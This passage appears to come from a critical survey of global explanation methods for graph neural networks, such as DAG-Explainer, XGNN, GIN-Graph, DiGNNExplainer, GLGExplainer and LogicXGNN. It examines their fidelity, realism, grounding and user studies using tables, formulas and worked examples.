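A self-support of 1.000 is less impressive if the fragment is rare. Two molecules picked at random from MUTAG have a 44% chance of both being mutagenic, and the mining threshold admits fragments that occur in only two molecules. The total support of the final sets would show how common their fragments are, but Lv and Chen do not list it in their table of results. If the network's class sizes match MUTAG's, the four fragments would need to occur in at least 62 of the 125 mutagenic molecules to equal the fidelity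 of a rule that calls every molecule mutagenic.

The two criteria still favor different explanations on other data. For the GCN's acyclic class, the sets from single runs have a mean score of 0.992 and a mean self-support of 0.582. The final explanation, a star-shaped fragment, has a lower score of 0.957 but a higher self-support of 0.826. Exhaustive search selected the same star, so the tuned weights in J favor better separation at a small loss of score. A user who put more weight on the score might prefer one of the other sets. Glocal's explanation had a lower score (0.521) and lower self-support (0.467) than either.

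On Highschool, the final set for the ordinary epidemic contains four fragments. One has a score of 0.83 and a self-support of 0.92, while another has 0.95 and 0.63. An average hides such differences. The set's average score is 0.918, below the 0.95 that Lv and Chen required on the sample during tuning.

These comparisons favour DAG-Explainer because they use quantities it is built to optimise. The average score is the term F, and self-support combines the two counts behind S and D. Lv and Chen also tuned the weights to keep denials low. XGNN doesn't try to match the data, and Glocal selects fragments by other measures, so their worse results are unsurprising. The tables show that DAG-Explainer meets its own objectives, but not whether its fragments describe the networks better. They also include no tests of fragments on new molecules.

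The claim that DAG-Explainer is fast also needs qualifying, because its final set requires 1,000 runs. On MUTAG, gSpan took 7 seconds to find the candidates and one run for the GCN took 0.2 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for XGNN, but 1,000 runs take about 214 seconds. On Highschool, a run took about 23 seconds, so 1,000 runs would take more than six hours if done one after another, while Glocal needed less than six minutes. DAG-Explainer can, however, reuse the mined candidates for any number of networks trained on the same dataset.

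### Can people use the explanations?

Only the user study tests the explanations without reusing terms of the objective. Lv and Chen recruited 40 computer science postgraduates, gave them explanations and 20 graphs from each dataset, and asked them to predict the network's answers. This task is forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as a substitute for fidelity. The classes were named A and B so that participants would not guess the true label from their own knowledge.

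DAG-Explainer's lead over Glocal was small on the two non-chemistry datasets, isAcyclic and Highschool. On isAcyclic, participants predicted the GCN's output with 91.0% accuracy using DAG-Explainer and 89.8% using Glocal. For the GIN, the figures were 88.1% and 88.0%. On Highschool, they were 85.0% and 81.8%. Lv and Chen do not report results for people who saw no explanation, so it is unclear how much either method helped.

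For MUTAG, participants selected the molecules they expected the network to class as mutagenic. Their accuracy for the GCN was 0.623 with DAG-Explainer's explanations, 0.552 with XGNN's and 0.462 with Glocal's. Glocal's fragment is in every molecule, and people who saw it selected 17 of the 20. People who saw XGNN's impossible molecules selected 1.5 on average, presumably because none of the 20 looked similar.

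DAG-Explainer's users also overlooked many of the molecules that the network classed as mutagenic. They selected about five molecules and missed 65%. For the GIN, they missed 81%, and their accuracy was 0.607, compared with 0.588 for Glocal and 0.560 for XGNN.

The reported error rates and numbers of selections are consistent only if the network classed 10 of the 20 molecules as mutagenic. On that assumption, the accuracies for the GCN are about 59%, 51% and 45%, slightly lower than the published figures but in the same order. A participant who selected nothing would have scored 50%, about nine percentage points below the accuracy people reached with the best explanations.

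Lv and Chen attribute the low accuracy on MUTAG to the chemical knowledge the task requires. But matching a drawn fragment to a drawn molecule takes little chemistry, and low coverage would also produce low accuracy. If the fragments occur in only a minority of the mutagenic molecules, someone who applies them correctly will miss the rest.

Most of the evidence for DAG-Explainer still comes from its creators, Lv and Chen. An index of papers from the main database conferences lists only four that cite their work, all from 2025 or 2026, and one of those is about the speed of training networks. The index omits machine-learning conferences, where a comparison with newer explainers might well appear.

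### Is the data side really about the data?

Support and denial use the classes the network assigns, so self-support is the fidelity of the rule "contains this fragment, so class c" on the graphs that contain the fragment. It is the share of those graphs for which the rule gives the network's answer. Lv and Chen classify this measure under data-awareness, but it tests whether the explanation is true of the network on real inputs, while their measure of faithfulness tests the network on a fragment that is usually an out-of-distribution input.

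Suppose a broken network classed every molecule in MUTAG as mutagenic. No fragment would have any denials, and every fragment would have a self-support of 1, including those most common in harmless molecules. DAG-Explainer would report perfect discrimination even though the network cannot tell mutagenic molecules from harmless ones. Using the true labels would avoid this problem, but it would penalise a fragment for accurately describing the network's mistakes, as in the example of the badly fitted model.

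Before the search starts, the mining step determines which fragments occur in the data. The trade-off between F and the other terms is then mostly between the network's behaviour on isolated fragments and its behaviour on whole graphs. A high score with poor self-support may mean that the rest of the graph often overrides the fragment. Adding the two numbers hides this difference, so a user would learn more by seeing them separately.

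### Patterns that no candidate can express

The mining step can also exclude rare but important patterns. With a threshold of 10%, a pattern that determines the network's output in 5% of the graphs can never appear in an explanation. If the network is meant to detect rare dangers, that may be the pattern a developer most needs to see. A lower threshold would include it, but mining would take longer and produce more candidates.

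The limit of seven nodes excludes larger patterns. A carbon ring with an NO2 group has nine atoms, not counting hydrogen, so GNNExplainer's fragment could not have been a candidate. Two NO2 groups on neighbouring atoms of a ring take up at least eight atoms, so no fragment of seven can express a rule that counts the NO2 groups on a ring. Yet the *GNNInterpreter* experiment suggests that the number of these groups can affect a network's output.

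A fragment also cannot express absence. Graphs in the acyclic class contain no loop, but every fragment of an acyclic graph can also occur in a graph that has a loop elsewhere. Lv and Chen attribute the high denials in that class to this overlap. The star with a self-support of 0.826 was the best available answer, but a person who took it as the network's rule would be wrong about every wheel-shaped graph that contains that star.

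*GnnXemplar* (2025) argues that explainers which search small graphs for repeated motifs fail on large real-world networks, where subgraphs seldom repeat and each node has many attributes. It addresses node classification, which means labelling individual nodes, such as the members of a social network. Lv and Chen expect their method to extend easily to this task by treating the neighbourhood used in each node's prediction as a small graph, but they tested it only on classifying whole graphs. If few neighbourhoods share a fragment, gSpan will return few candidates for J to rank.

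## Can inputs generated to maximise a score be kept realistic?

A program that builds new inputs can go beyond the fragments in a dataset, so it can produce explanations that DAG-Explainer never considers. But if it searches only for the highest score, it tends to produce inputs that are unlike the data. Researchers therefore add a generative prior, a preference for realistic inputs that they either write by hand or learn from examples. Priors make the results more realistic, but a strong prior does this for almost any network, so it is hard to tell which parts of an explanation come from the network and which from the prior.

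### Activation maximisation

The technique began with image networks, under the name activation maximisation. A program starts from a blank or random image, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise a chosen output, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class c, they searched for an image I that maximises

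S_c(I) − α·‖I‖².

Here S_c(I) is the network's score for the class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Pixel values were centred on zero, so the penalty discourages extreme values. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities, because a search can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others.

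This penalty limits how extreme the image becomes, but it contains almost no information about what photographs look like. It also fails to produce realistic inputs for the two-feature model 3·x1 − 2·x2. If the features can take any value, 3·x1 − 2·x2 − α(x1² + x2²) is largest at (1.5/α, −1/α). A larger α brings this point closer to zero, but x1 and x2 still have opposite signs, whereas in the data they are always equal.

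Images generated for a network without any constraint are mostly noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to the technique, shows images full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. It traces these patterns partly to layers that skip or pool neighbouring pixels, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but says they are not fully understood. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with barely noticeable changes that alter a network's answer.

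The guide describes two kinds of hand-written remedy. One is to blur the image at every step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also weakens real edges. The other is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Both kinds rely on general assumptions about pictures and need no training images, just as a chemist might limit the number of bonds per atom without looking at a particular set of molecules.

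### Learned image generators

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-written assumptions with a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Its training had three aims. The image had to be close to the photograph from which the code came, produce similar internal activations in an image network, and be hard for a third network to distinguish from a real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the code y that maximises

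Φ_h(G(y)) − α·‖y‖,

where G(y) is the generated image and Φ_h is the activation of the unit they wanted to explain. They used a small penalty (α = 0.005) and kept each number in the code within a range calculated from real photographs. The search can only return images that the generator is able to draw, and many of them look almost like photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings for realism. They tried random combinations of penalty, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded to an image and how recognisable the image was, so choosing by appearance does not select for a strong response.

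Suppose that, in the two-feature example, a perfect prior restricts the generator to points on the diagonal, where the data lie. The search then returns (1, 1) for each of the models x1, x2 and 3·x1 − 2·x2. This result is realistic and correctly identifies the highest-scoring real case, but unlike the unconstrained result (1, 0), it does not show that x2 lowers the third model's output.

A weaker prior keeps some of this information. If the search maximises 3·x1 − 2·x2 − β(x1 − x2)² within the unit square, it returns (1, 0.5) for β = 2 and (1, 0.9) for β = 10. For the model x1, any positive β gives (1, 1). The difference between the models is therefore visible at moderate strengths but shrinks as the prior gets stronger. *Feature Visualization* describes the same spectrum for images, from adversarial patterns to real dataset examples. Strong priors give more realistic results but a greater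 risk of misleading correlations.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph alone does not show whether the grass contributes to the response. They argue that if an image synthesised for the unit also contains grass, we can be more confident that it does. This argument is weaker when the image comes from a learned generator. Lawn mowers in photographs usually stand on grass, so the generator may draw grass along with the mower even if the unit doesn't respond to the grass.

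Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the images' global structure, colour and sharpness came from the prior alone. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For one network, they cut the altered classes' photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order. For another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. With the same generator as before, the images for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, so these properties do not come from the prior alone. But the researchers judged the images by eye, and the experiment did not test whether the generator adds background objects that the network ignores.

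A second experiment examined school buses, which the method often showed in fragments or off-centre. Only 2% of the training photographs in that class showed a bus in a standard view. When the researchers moved those photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, the images generated for the new class showed whole buses with wheels and windows. This suggests that the odd images reflected the variety of the training data. But the method also drew human and animal faces badly, and image quality fell for networks built differently from the one used to train the generator. A missing feature can therefore also result from the generator's limitations.

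Generated inputs are most useful when somebody can check what they suggest. Nguyen and colleagues generated videos for a network that recognises human activities, and the frames did not flow smoothly. This suggested that the network ignored frame order. They tested this by shuffling the frames of a real video, and the network's classification barely changed.

### Do generated images help people predict a network?

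The main practical argument for generated images is that they isolate what causes a response, whereas real photographs also contain things that merely appear alongside the cause. Two studies from the same research group tested whether this isolation helps people.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a form of forward simulation. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions. These images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs that produced extreme activations. Participants then saw two new photographs, only one of which activated the feature map strongly, and had to pick that one.

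In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with real photographs. Real photographs were also better when people saw only one reference image (73% against 64%). Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did only slightly better on feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones.

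Borowski and colleagues defend comparing the two kinds of reference image on photographs alone, arguing that an explanation is mainly meant to describe how units behave on natural inputs. For that purpose the comparison is fair, and the real examples are clearly better. This result does not show that they would be better for predicting responses to unusual inputs, such as (1, 0) in the two-feature example. The test photographs also came from the extremes of activation, which makes the task easier than predicting a typical response.

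The second study addressed causes more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a square patch. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation as much as possible and the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The study involved 323 crowdsourced participants and two of the researchers. Five groups saw different reference images.

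Without any reference images, people were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, but real photographs, blurred photographs and a mix of real and synthetic images all gave 66–67%. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered reached 63% without any explanation. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but there was no sign that they provided the special causal information that was supposed to justify them.

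The low accuracy is partly due to the task. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the pattern that mattered, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. The two researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd, so carelessness among the crowd is an unlikely explanation.

The problem seems to persist in newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports extensive human experiments on several image models and finds that individual units did not become easier to interpret with larger models, larger datasets, or different architectures or training schemes. A developer can also alter a network to make its visualisations mislead people.

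### Graph generators guided by rules or embeddings

Gradient ascent does not transfer directly to graphs because it changes an input in small steps, and a bond in a molecule, for example, is either present or absent. Methods for graph networks differ in how they get around this problem and in where they use the training data.

XGNN uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to generate graphs. Its generator adds one edge at a time, and the reward depends on the network's score for the growing graph. According to *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025), somebody has to write rules for each dataset that describe what realistic graphs look like. The results can be only as realistic as these rules require, and the rules can miss serious errors, such as the impossible oxygen atoms that Lv and Chen found in XGNN's output.

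GNNInterpreter instead learns a probability for every possible node and edge, then samples graphs from these probabilities. It raises both the class score and the similarity between the graph's embedding and an average embedding of real graphs. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network computes for a graph before its final decision. The method therefore uses the real graphs only through the average of their embeddings.

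This is a weak test of realism, because two very different graphs can have similar embeddings. In the two-feature example, a network that computes x1 and discards x2 has the same embedding for (1, 0) as for (1, 1), so the similarity term could not steer the search away from the unrealistic point. Yue and colleagues show two graphs for MUTAG's non-mutagenic class with scores of nearly 100% and similarities above 0.9. In the first, almost every atom is bonded to every other. The second is a single chain of atoms. GNNInterpreter also caps the number of edges, which excludes the first graph but not the second.

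### An adversarial generator

*GIN-Graph*'s own method uses whole training graphs. It trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into graphs and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. A mathematical approximation lets gradients pass through the yes-or-no choice of each edge. The generator is trained to minimise

L_G + w·L_c.

L_G is minus the discriminator's average output for generated graphs, so it falls as these graphs become harder to distinguish from real ones. L_c is the cross-entropy for the class, which here equals minus the logarithm of the explained network's score. The weight w balances realism against score, much as λ1 and λ2 do in DAG-Explainer. A further penalty limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change. With that limit, the gap between its average outputs for real and generated graphs approximates the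 Wasserstein distance, the least amount of change that would turn one collection into the other.

After training, Yue and colleagues rate each graph with a validation score,

v = (s · p · d)^(1/3).

Here s is the similarity to the average embedding, p is the network's score for the class, and d measures how typical the graph's number of edges per node is. It is calculated as d = exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)), where x is the number of edges per node in the generated graph, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number for real graphs of the class. The paper's standard filter also excludes any graph for which x is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

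For the non-mutagenic class, μ is 1.12 and σ is 0.044. A ring of six carbon atoms has six bonds, so x = 1 and d is 0.024. Even with perfect values for s and p, its v would be 0.29. If the mutagenic class has similar figures, the filter would exclude a lone NO2 group, which has two bonds for three atoms, though Yue and colleagues give NO2 as an example of a small-scale explanation. But an oxygen atom with six bonds would not lower d if the molecule as a whole had a typical number of bonds.

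On the mutagenic class, the ten best graphs from *GIN-Graph* had an average v of 0.984, compared with 0.912 for GNNInterpreter. For the hundred best, the averages were 0.876 and 0.417. Yue and colleagues do not report network scores and realism separately, but v gives a rough lower bound on each. None of the three factors can exceed 1, so a graph with a v of 0.984 must score at least 0.95 on every factor, and a graph with a v of 0.876 at least 0.67. The best graphs therefore do well on both criteria as measured here, while many of the others may be weak on one. On two classes of a synthetic dataset, even the ten best graphs had averages below 0.01.

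The generated graphs are less encouraging than their scores. According to Yue and colleagues, *GIN-Graph* reproduced the carbon structure of MUTAG's molecules, but neither method showed that both NO2 and NH2 groups are strong evidence of mutagenicity. Carbon rings make a molecule look realistic but don't separate the classes. The researchers also tried removing seemingly irrelevant nodes from the training graphs first. The reduced molecules tended to keep their NO2 groups, but the removal could break the carbon rings, and the explanations then lost their realistic chemical structure. On synthetic graphs with planted patterns, they concluded that the patterns most important to the network were not the ones with the highest scores.

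### Generating first and selecting afterwards

*Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* separates realism from the score altogether. Its method, DiGNNExplainer, handles heterogeneous graphs, whose nodes are of several types, such as authors, papers and conferences. It uses diffusion, which adds random changes to real graphs until only noise is left and trains a generator to reverse the process. The generator's loss is

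L_nodes + w·L_edges,

where the two terms are the cross-entropy errors in recovering the types of the nodes and edges. The network to be explained plays no part in this training. A separate diffusion model generates node features, such as an author's keywords.

The method generates 1,536 candidate graphs per dataset, discards any that link node types in ways the data do not allow, and selects the highest-scoring graph for each class. On MUTAG, 731 of the candidates were connected graphs. On DBLP, a citation network, 231 passed the check. The score is used only to rank finished graphs, so it cannot push them towards an extreme. But if the generator never produces a pattern that strongly affects the model, selection cannot find it.

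To measure realism, the paper uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of items within two collections with the average similarity between them. With a similarity function k, generated items x and x′, and real items y and y′,

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y).

Lower values mean more similar collections. The items here are summaries of graphs, so each kind of realism gets its own value. "Degree" is the number of edges at each node, "clustering" reflects how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and "spectrum" summarises the overall pattern of connections using the eigenvalues of a matrix. Predictive faithfulness is the network's score for the selected graph, averaged over the classes, which is the same idea as Lv and Chen's score faithfulness. The results for MUTAG include D4Explainer, an earlier diffusion method that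 does not support different node types.

| Method | Predictive faithfulness | Degree MMD | Clustering MMD | Spectrum MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.952 | 0.216 | 0.853 | 0.080 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.780 | 0.240 | 1.002 | 0.071 |
| D4Explainer | 0.433 | 0.603 | 0.033 | 0.587 |
| DiGNNExplainer | 1.000 | 0.213 | 0.000 | 1.042 |

DiGNNExplainer has the best values in three columns and by far the worst in the fourth. Its spectrum distance was larger than those of all three rivals on all seven datasets, so the paper's claim that the method generates the most realistic graphs holds only for some kinds of realism. The perfect clustering value is also easy to achieve, because clustering depends on triangles and the rings in these molecules mostly have five or six atoms, so a generator only has to avoid triangles.

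The comparison also treats every node in MUTAG as the same kind of atom, so none of these distances can detect an oxygen atom with too many bonds. XGNN's degree distance is almost as good as DiGNNExplainer's, even though XGNN generates impossible molecules.

The faithfulness results also need care, because most of DiGNNExplainer's apparent advantage comes from explaining a different network from its rivals. On DBLP, its predictive faithfulness was 0.999, while the best rival reached 0.561. The rivals could not handle the full data, so they explained a simpler network trained on a version with only node types. When DiGNNExplainer explained a network of that simpler kind, its score fell to 0.641. On IMDB, a dataset about films, it fell from 0.974 to 0.410, against 0.394 for the best rival.

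On each of the four synthetic datasets, at least one other method scored higher than DiGNNExplainer. The paper attributes this to networks that rarely predict some of the classes. That may be part of the reason, but D4Explainer reached 0.666 on one of these datasets, where DiGNNExplainer reached 0.432. Selecting from a fixed pool of realistic graphs may also give lower scores than searching for graphs that score highly.

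High scores also occurred without realistic features. On IMDB, a simpler generator had a predictive faithfulness of 0.999, even though its film features had a cosine similarity of 0.0 to the real ones. The researchers suggest that its features for other kinds of node were more realistic, but a reader could not tell from the score alone that the film features were wrong.

Training the generators is slow. On MUTAG the whole procedure took 6,910 seconds, compared with 27 for XGNN and 5 for GNNInterpreter. However, the candidates do not depend on the network being explained, so someone explaining several networks trained on the same data could reuse them. The candidates could also serve as a control. If a carbon ring appears in nearly all of them, its presence in the selected graph is little evidence about the network. A feature that is rare among the candidates but common among the highest-scoring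 ones is better evidence.

### Other ways to stay close to the data

*GCFX*, a newer method, generates counterfactuals, which are graphs altered so that the network's prediction changes. It trains a generator on graphs of the target class, then selects a small set of counterfactuals that accounts for as many of those graphs as possible. The method therefore uses the training data both to train the generator and to select the counterfactuals, and the selection resembles the coverage term in DAG-Explainer. Because the counterfactuals show what would change the network's prediction, they need not look like typical members of the class.

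*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes training a substitute network to handle unusual inputs instead of making the inputs more realistic. Many instance-level methods give edges fractional weights while they search for the important ones, although the original network has only processed graphs whose edges are present or absent. The substitute's scores may be more reliable, but they describe the substitute, so someone still has to show that the original network behaves in the same way.

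## Do rules and prototypes drawn from real data meet both criteria?

Rules and prototypes drawn from real data can meet both criteria, but using real data guarantees only that the pieces of an explanation occur in the data. Most methods sort these pieces into abstract groups, learn a rule over the groups, and then show the user one example of each group. An explanation can become less faithful at every step, and researchers have often measured fidelity before the last step. Rules over ordinary features, such as age or income, have a related weakness because they can hold for every input that occurs but fail for inputs that never do.

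### From fragments to concepts

The PAGE method clusters the embeddings that a graph network computes for real graphs, then extracts a subgraph shared by the graphs in each cluster. The clusters reflect the network, because graphs with similar embeddings tend to get similar scores. But graphs can share a fragment that has nothing to do with the network's decision, so the common subgraph may not reflect the network. Every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, for example, so any cluster shares that group, whether or not its molecules are mutagenic. Someone still has to test how the network responds to the shared fragment.

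GLGExplainer produces a logical formula instead of a single prototype. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, build it in four steps:

1. An instance-level method, PGExplainer, weights the edges of each graph by importance. The edges above a threshold form one or more fragments.
2. A second graph network turns each fragment into an embedding, and GLGExplainer assigns the fragment to the nearest of a few learned prototypes. The fragments that share a prototype form a "concept".
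3. A small logic network learns to predict the original network's output from the concepts present in a graph. Its result is a formula such as "class 1 if the graph contains concepts A and B".
4. For each concept, the user sees the real fragment closest to the prototype.

Azzolin and colleagues call the approach "inherently faithful to the data domain" because all the fragments come from input graphs. This meets one half of data-awareness, that the fragments occur in the data. It does not imply that the fragments separate the classes, or that the formula is true of the network.

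The best evidence that the formula can be faithful to the network comes from BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 random graphs with houses, wheels and grids attached. A graph's correct label is class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes. GLGExplainer had a fidelity of 96% on test graphs. The network misclassified every training graph that contained all three shapes, and the formula put these graphs in the same wrong class, whereas a formula that only restated the labelling rule would have classified them correctly.

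The result for Mutagenicity, the larger of the two mutagen datasets, is less convincing. Fidelity was 81%, and the formula amounted to "mutagenic if it contains NO2". But Azzolin and colleagues had set the threshold in step 1 to the value at which PGExplainer best matched the motifs that chemists already associate with mutagenicity, so prior knowledge helped find the nitro group. The only other concept was "Others", a collection of fragments that match no known motif. Its purity score was perfect because the evaluation treated "Others" as a label like any other, but one representative fragment cannot show what such a collection has in common.

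Azzolin and colleagues concede that the quality of the instance-level explanations directly affects fidelity. If the concepts show no pattern specific to a class, the logic network cannot copy the model. They therefore suggest that fidelity could measure the quality of these explanations. But high fidelity would be weak evidence that the explanations are good. In the two-feature example, the rule about x2 had perfect fidelity on the training data to a model that ignores x2.

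### Fidelity to concepts that users never see

GLGExplainer's fidelity is measured on the logic network in step 3, which uses concepts, and not on the fragments that users see in step 4. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that rule-based methods for graph networks generally have this fault. Their other main example is GraphTrail, which forms logical formulas over concepts mined from computation trees. A computation tree records how information from surrounding nodes reaches a given node, layer by layer. GraphTrail converts the trees back into subgraphs for the user, and a formula can match the network well when evaluated on the trees even if the subgraphs match nothing in the data.

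To measure the effect, Geng and colleagues replace each concept in a formula with the subgraphs shown to the user and search for them in test graphs. A rule gives an answer only if exactly one class's condition holds. Their data-grounded fidelity is

Fid_D = Σ w(G)·[rule's answer = network's answer] / Σ w(G),

where the sums run over the test graphs, the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, and w(G) is a weight for the class that the network assigns to G. The weights compensate for unequal class sizes. In the two-class datasets they appear to give each class half the total, so a rule that always names the same class scores 50%.

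The table compares fidelity in concept space with data-grounded fidelity, as percentages averaged over three runs. BBBP labels molecules by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, and NCI1 labels them by anticancer activity. The graphs in this version of IMDB link actors who appeared together.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
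|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail's result on BBBP shows the problem most clearly. None of the subgraphs it produced for this dataset was chemically valid, so none could occur in a molecule. GraphTrail generates a rule for only one class and assigns everything else to the other. Because the rule never applied, every molecule was assigned to the same class and the score was exactly 50% in every run, even though fidelity in concept space was 97%.

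GLGExplainer's low scores have more than one cause. On BBBP, NCI1 and IMDB, its fidelity was already between 52% and 58% in concept space, so users could learn little from the formulas even before grounding. Grounding then created conflicts. On Mutagenicity, a fragment for one class was part of a larger fragment for the other, so any molecule with the larger fragment satisfied the conditions for both classes. Geng and colleagues count an ambiguous answer as wrong, so a method can score far below 50%. Guessing in those cases would have brought the score closer to 50%.

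These figures come from a competitor, and some are hard to reconcile with the original work. Azzolin and colleagues reported that GLGExplainer had a fidelity of 96% on BAMultiShapes and 81% on Mutagenicity, while Geng and colleagues obtained 57.5% and 62.2%. Geng and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as close to the published ones. The two groups explained different networks, and Geng and colleagues supplied GLGExplainer with concepts from their own method instead of the domain knowledge it requires. They report that GLGExplainer's creators also had trouble reproducing their results because training is highly random.

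A programming error explains part of GraphTrail's fall. When rebuilding a subgraph, GraphTrail's code relies on two lists of nodes being in the same order. They may not be, so atoms can end up in the wrong positions. A comment in the code marks the assumption as incorrect. According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail's creators acknowledged the error and said it doesn't affect fidelity because they calculate that from the trees. They also confirmed that the subgraphs vary from run to run and that they had redrawn the published ones by hand. With the error corrected, GraphTrail might lose much less in grounding. On IMDB, however, nodes have no features to misplace, so the error probably doesn't explain the drop from 67% to 35%.

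Geng and colleagues also overstate GraphTrail's weaknesses in their introduction, where they report a concept-space fidelity of 66% on Mutagenicity and no valid subgraphs. Their tables show a fidelity of 73.9%, with 61.9% of the subgraphs valid. The 66% appears to be the grounded fidelity.

### How LogicXGNN grounds its rules

LogicXGNN starts from the neighbourhood that determines each node's embedding and gives all neighbourhoods of the same shape the same identifier, whatever atoms they contain. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the embeddings of whole graphs. The tree shows which numbers in the embedding matter and at what thresholds. For every node, LogicXGNN records whether the node's own numbers reach those thresholds. A shape together with one pattern of these yes-or-no answers is a "predicate", the equivalent of a concept.

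A second decision tree learns the class rules from the predicates present in each training graph. A final set of trees grounds the predicates in the input features. Where neighbourhoods have the same shape but different patterns, a tree learns to distinguish the patterns by features such as which atoms occupy which positions. Positions that are interchangeable by symmetry count as one, so the rule does not depend on the order in which a computer lists the atoms.

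Geng and colleagues illustrate this with five small graphs and a one-layer network. A threshold of 0.18 on one number in the embedding is enough to separate the classes. The method finds six predicates. Two of them have the same shape, and grounding shows that they differ only in whether the central node is type A or type B. A third represents a node with exactly two edges. The final rule uses only this third predicate and puts a graph in class 1 if it contains such a node, and in class 0 otherwise.

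Rules for real molecules are much harder to read. For example, one predicate on BBBP holds if a certain position contains exactly one oxygen and the neighbourhood has at least one carbon–oxygen bond in a certain place. It also holds if that position contains no oxygen and that place has at least two carbon–oxygen bonds and no carbon–nitrogen bonds. The class rules combine several such predicates. Users also see the five most common real fragments for each predicate, which show its range better than one example would.

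LogicXGNN has the highest grounded score on all five datasets, with an average lead of 21 percentage points over the better of the other two methods. On BAMultiShapes the lead is only 3 points, about the same as the variation in GraphTrail's score between runs. LogicXGNN took about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity, compared with 12 minutes for GLGExplainer and more than five hours for GraphTrail. It was also the only method to finish within 12 hours on three much larger datasets of online communities. Its fidelity was 87% on Reddit, 65% on GitHub and 60% on Twitch. The Twitch figure is not far above the 50% that a constant answer would score.

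The comparison is not quite even, because the earlier methods count a concept as present only if a test graph contains the exact subgraph, while LogicXGNN also counts it if a neighbourhood of the right shape satisfies the learned grounding rule. This is reasonable, since users see those rules too, but someone who looked only at the pictured fragments would predict the network's output less accurately than the scores suggest. Geng and colleagues also report the best result across several tree depths, which tends to favour their method.

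They add three measures of how useful the fragments are. Validity is the share of fragments that correspond to real ones in the dataset, so it covers the occurrence half of data-awareness. LogicXGNN scored 100%, and GLGExplainer also scored 100% on Mutagenicity. Coverage is the share of a class that the rule still classifies correctly once invalid fragments are removed. On Mutagenicity, coverage of the two classes was 80% and 83% for LogicXGNN, 6% and 75% for GLGExplainer, and 0% and 78% for GraphTrail. On BBBP, LogicXGNN's coverage fell to 48% for one class.

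The third measure, stability, is the number of fragments that recur in all three runs divided by the largest number found in any one run. LogicXGNN reached 67% on Mutagenicity, compared with 40% for GLGExplainer and 38% for GraphTrail. But each run retrained the network, and as the experiment with parentheses showed, networks trained from different random seeds can follow different rules. Faithful explanations of such networks should differ, so high stability is a clear advantage only when the network stays the same.

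A more serious concern is that LogicXGNN may miss a network's systematic errors, because it learns its class rules from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. Geng and colleagues count it as a success that LogicXGNN recovers the true labelling rule on BAMultiShapes. But the network they explained classified only 80.5% of the graphs correctly, so a fully faithful explanation should have departed from that rule. GLGExplainer's formula gives the wrong class for graphs that contain all three shapes, which is better evidence of faithfulness on this point.

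### Rules that hold for possible inputs only

For graphs, it is hard to ensure that a rule refers to something real. A rule over ordinary features always has a clear meaning, but we still have to decide whether it must hold for every combination of values or only for those that can occur.

Suppose a classifier gives a positive answer only to patients recorded as both pregnant and female. The shortest rule that is correct for every conceivable record is "positive if pregnant and female". If pregnancy implies being female, "positive if pregnant" is enough. The shorter rule is wrong about a record marked "pregnant" and "not female", but no accurate record has that combination.

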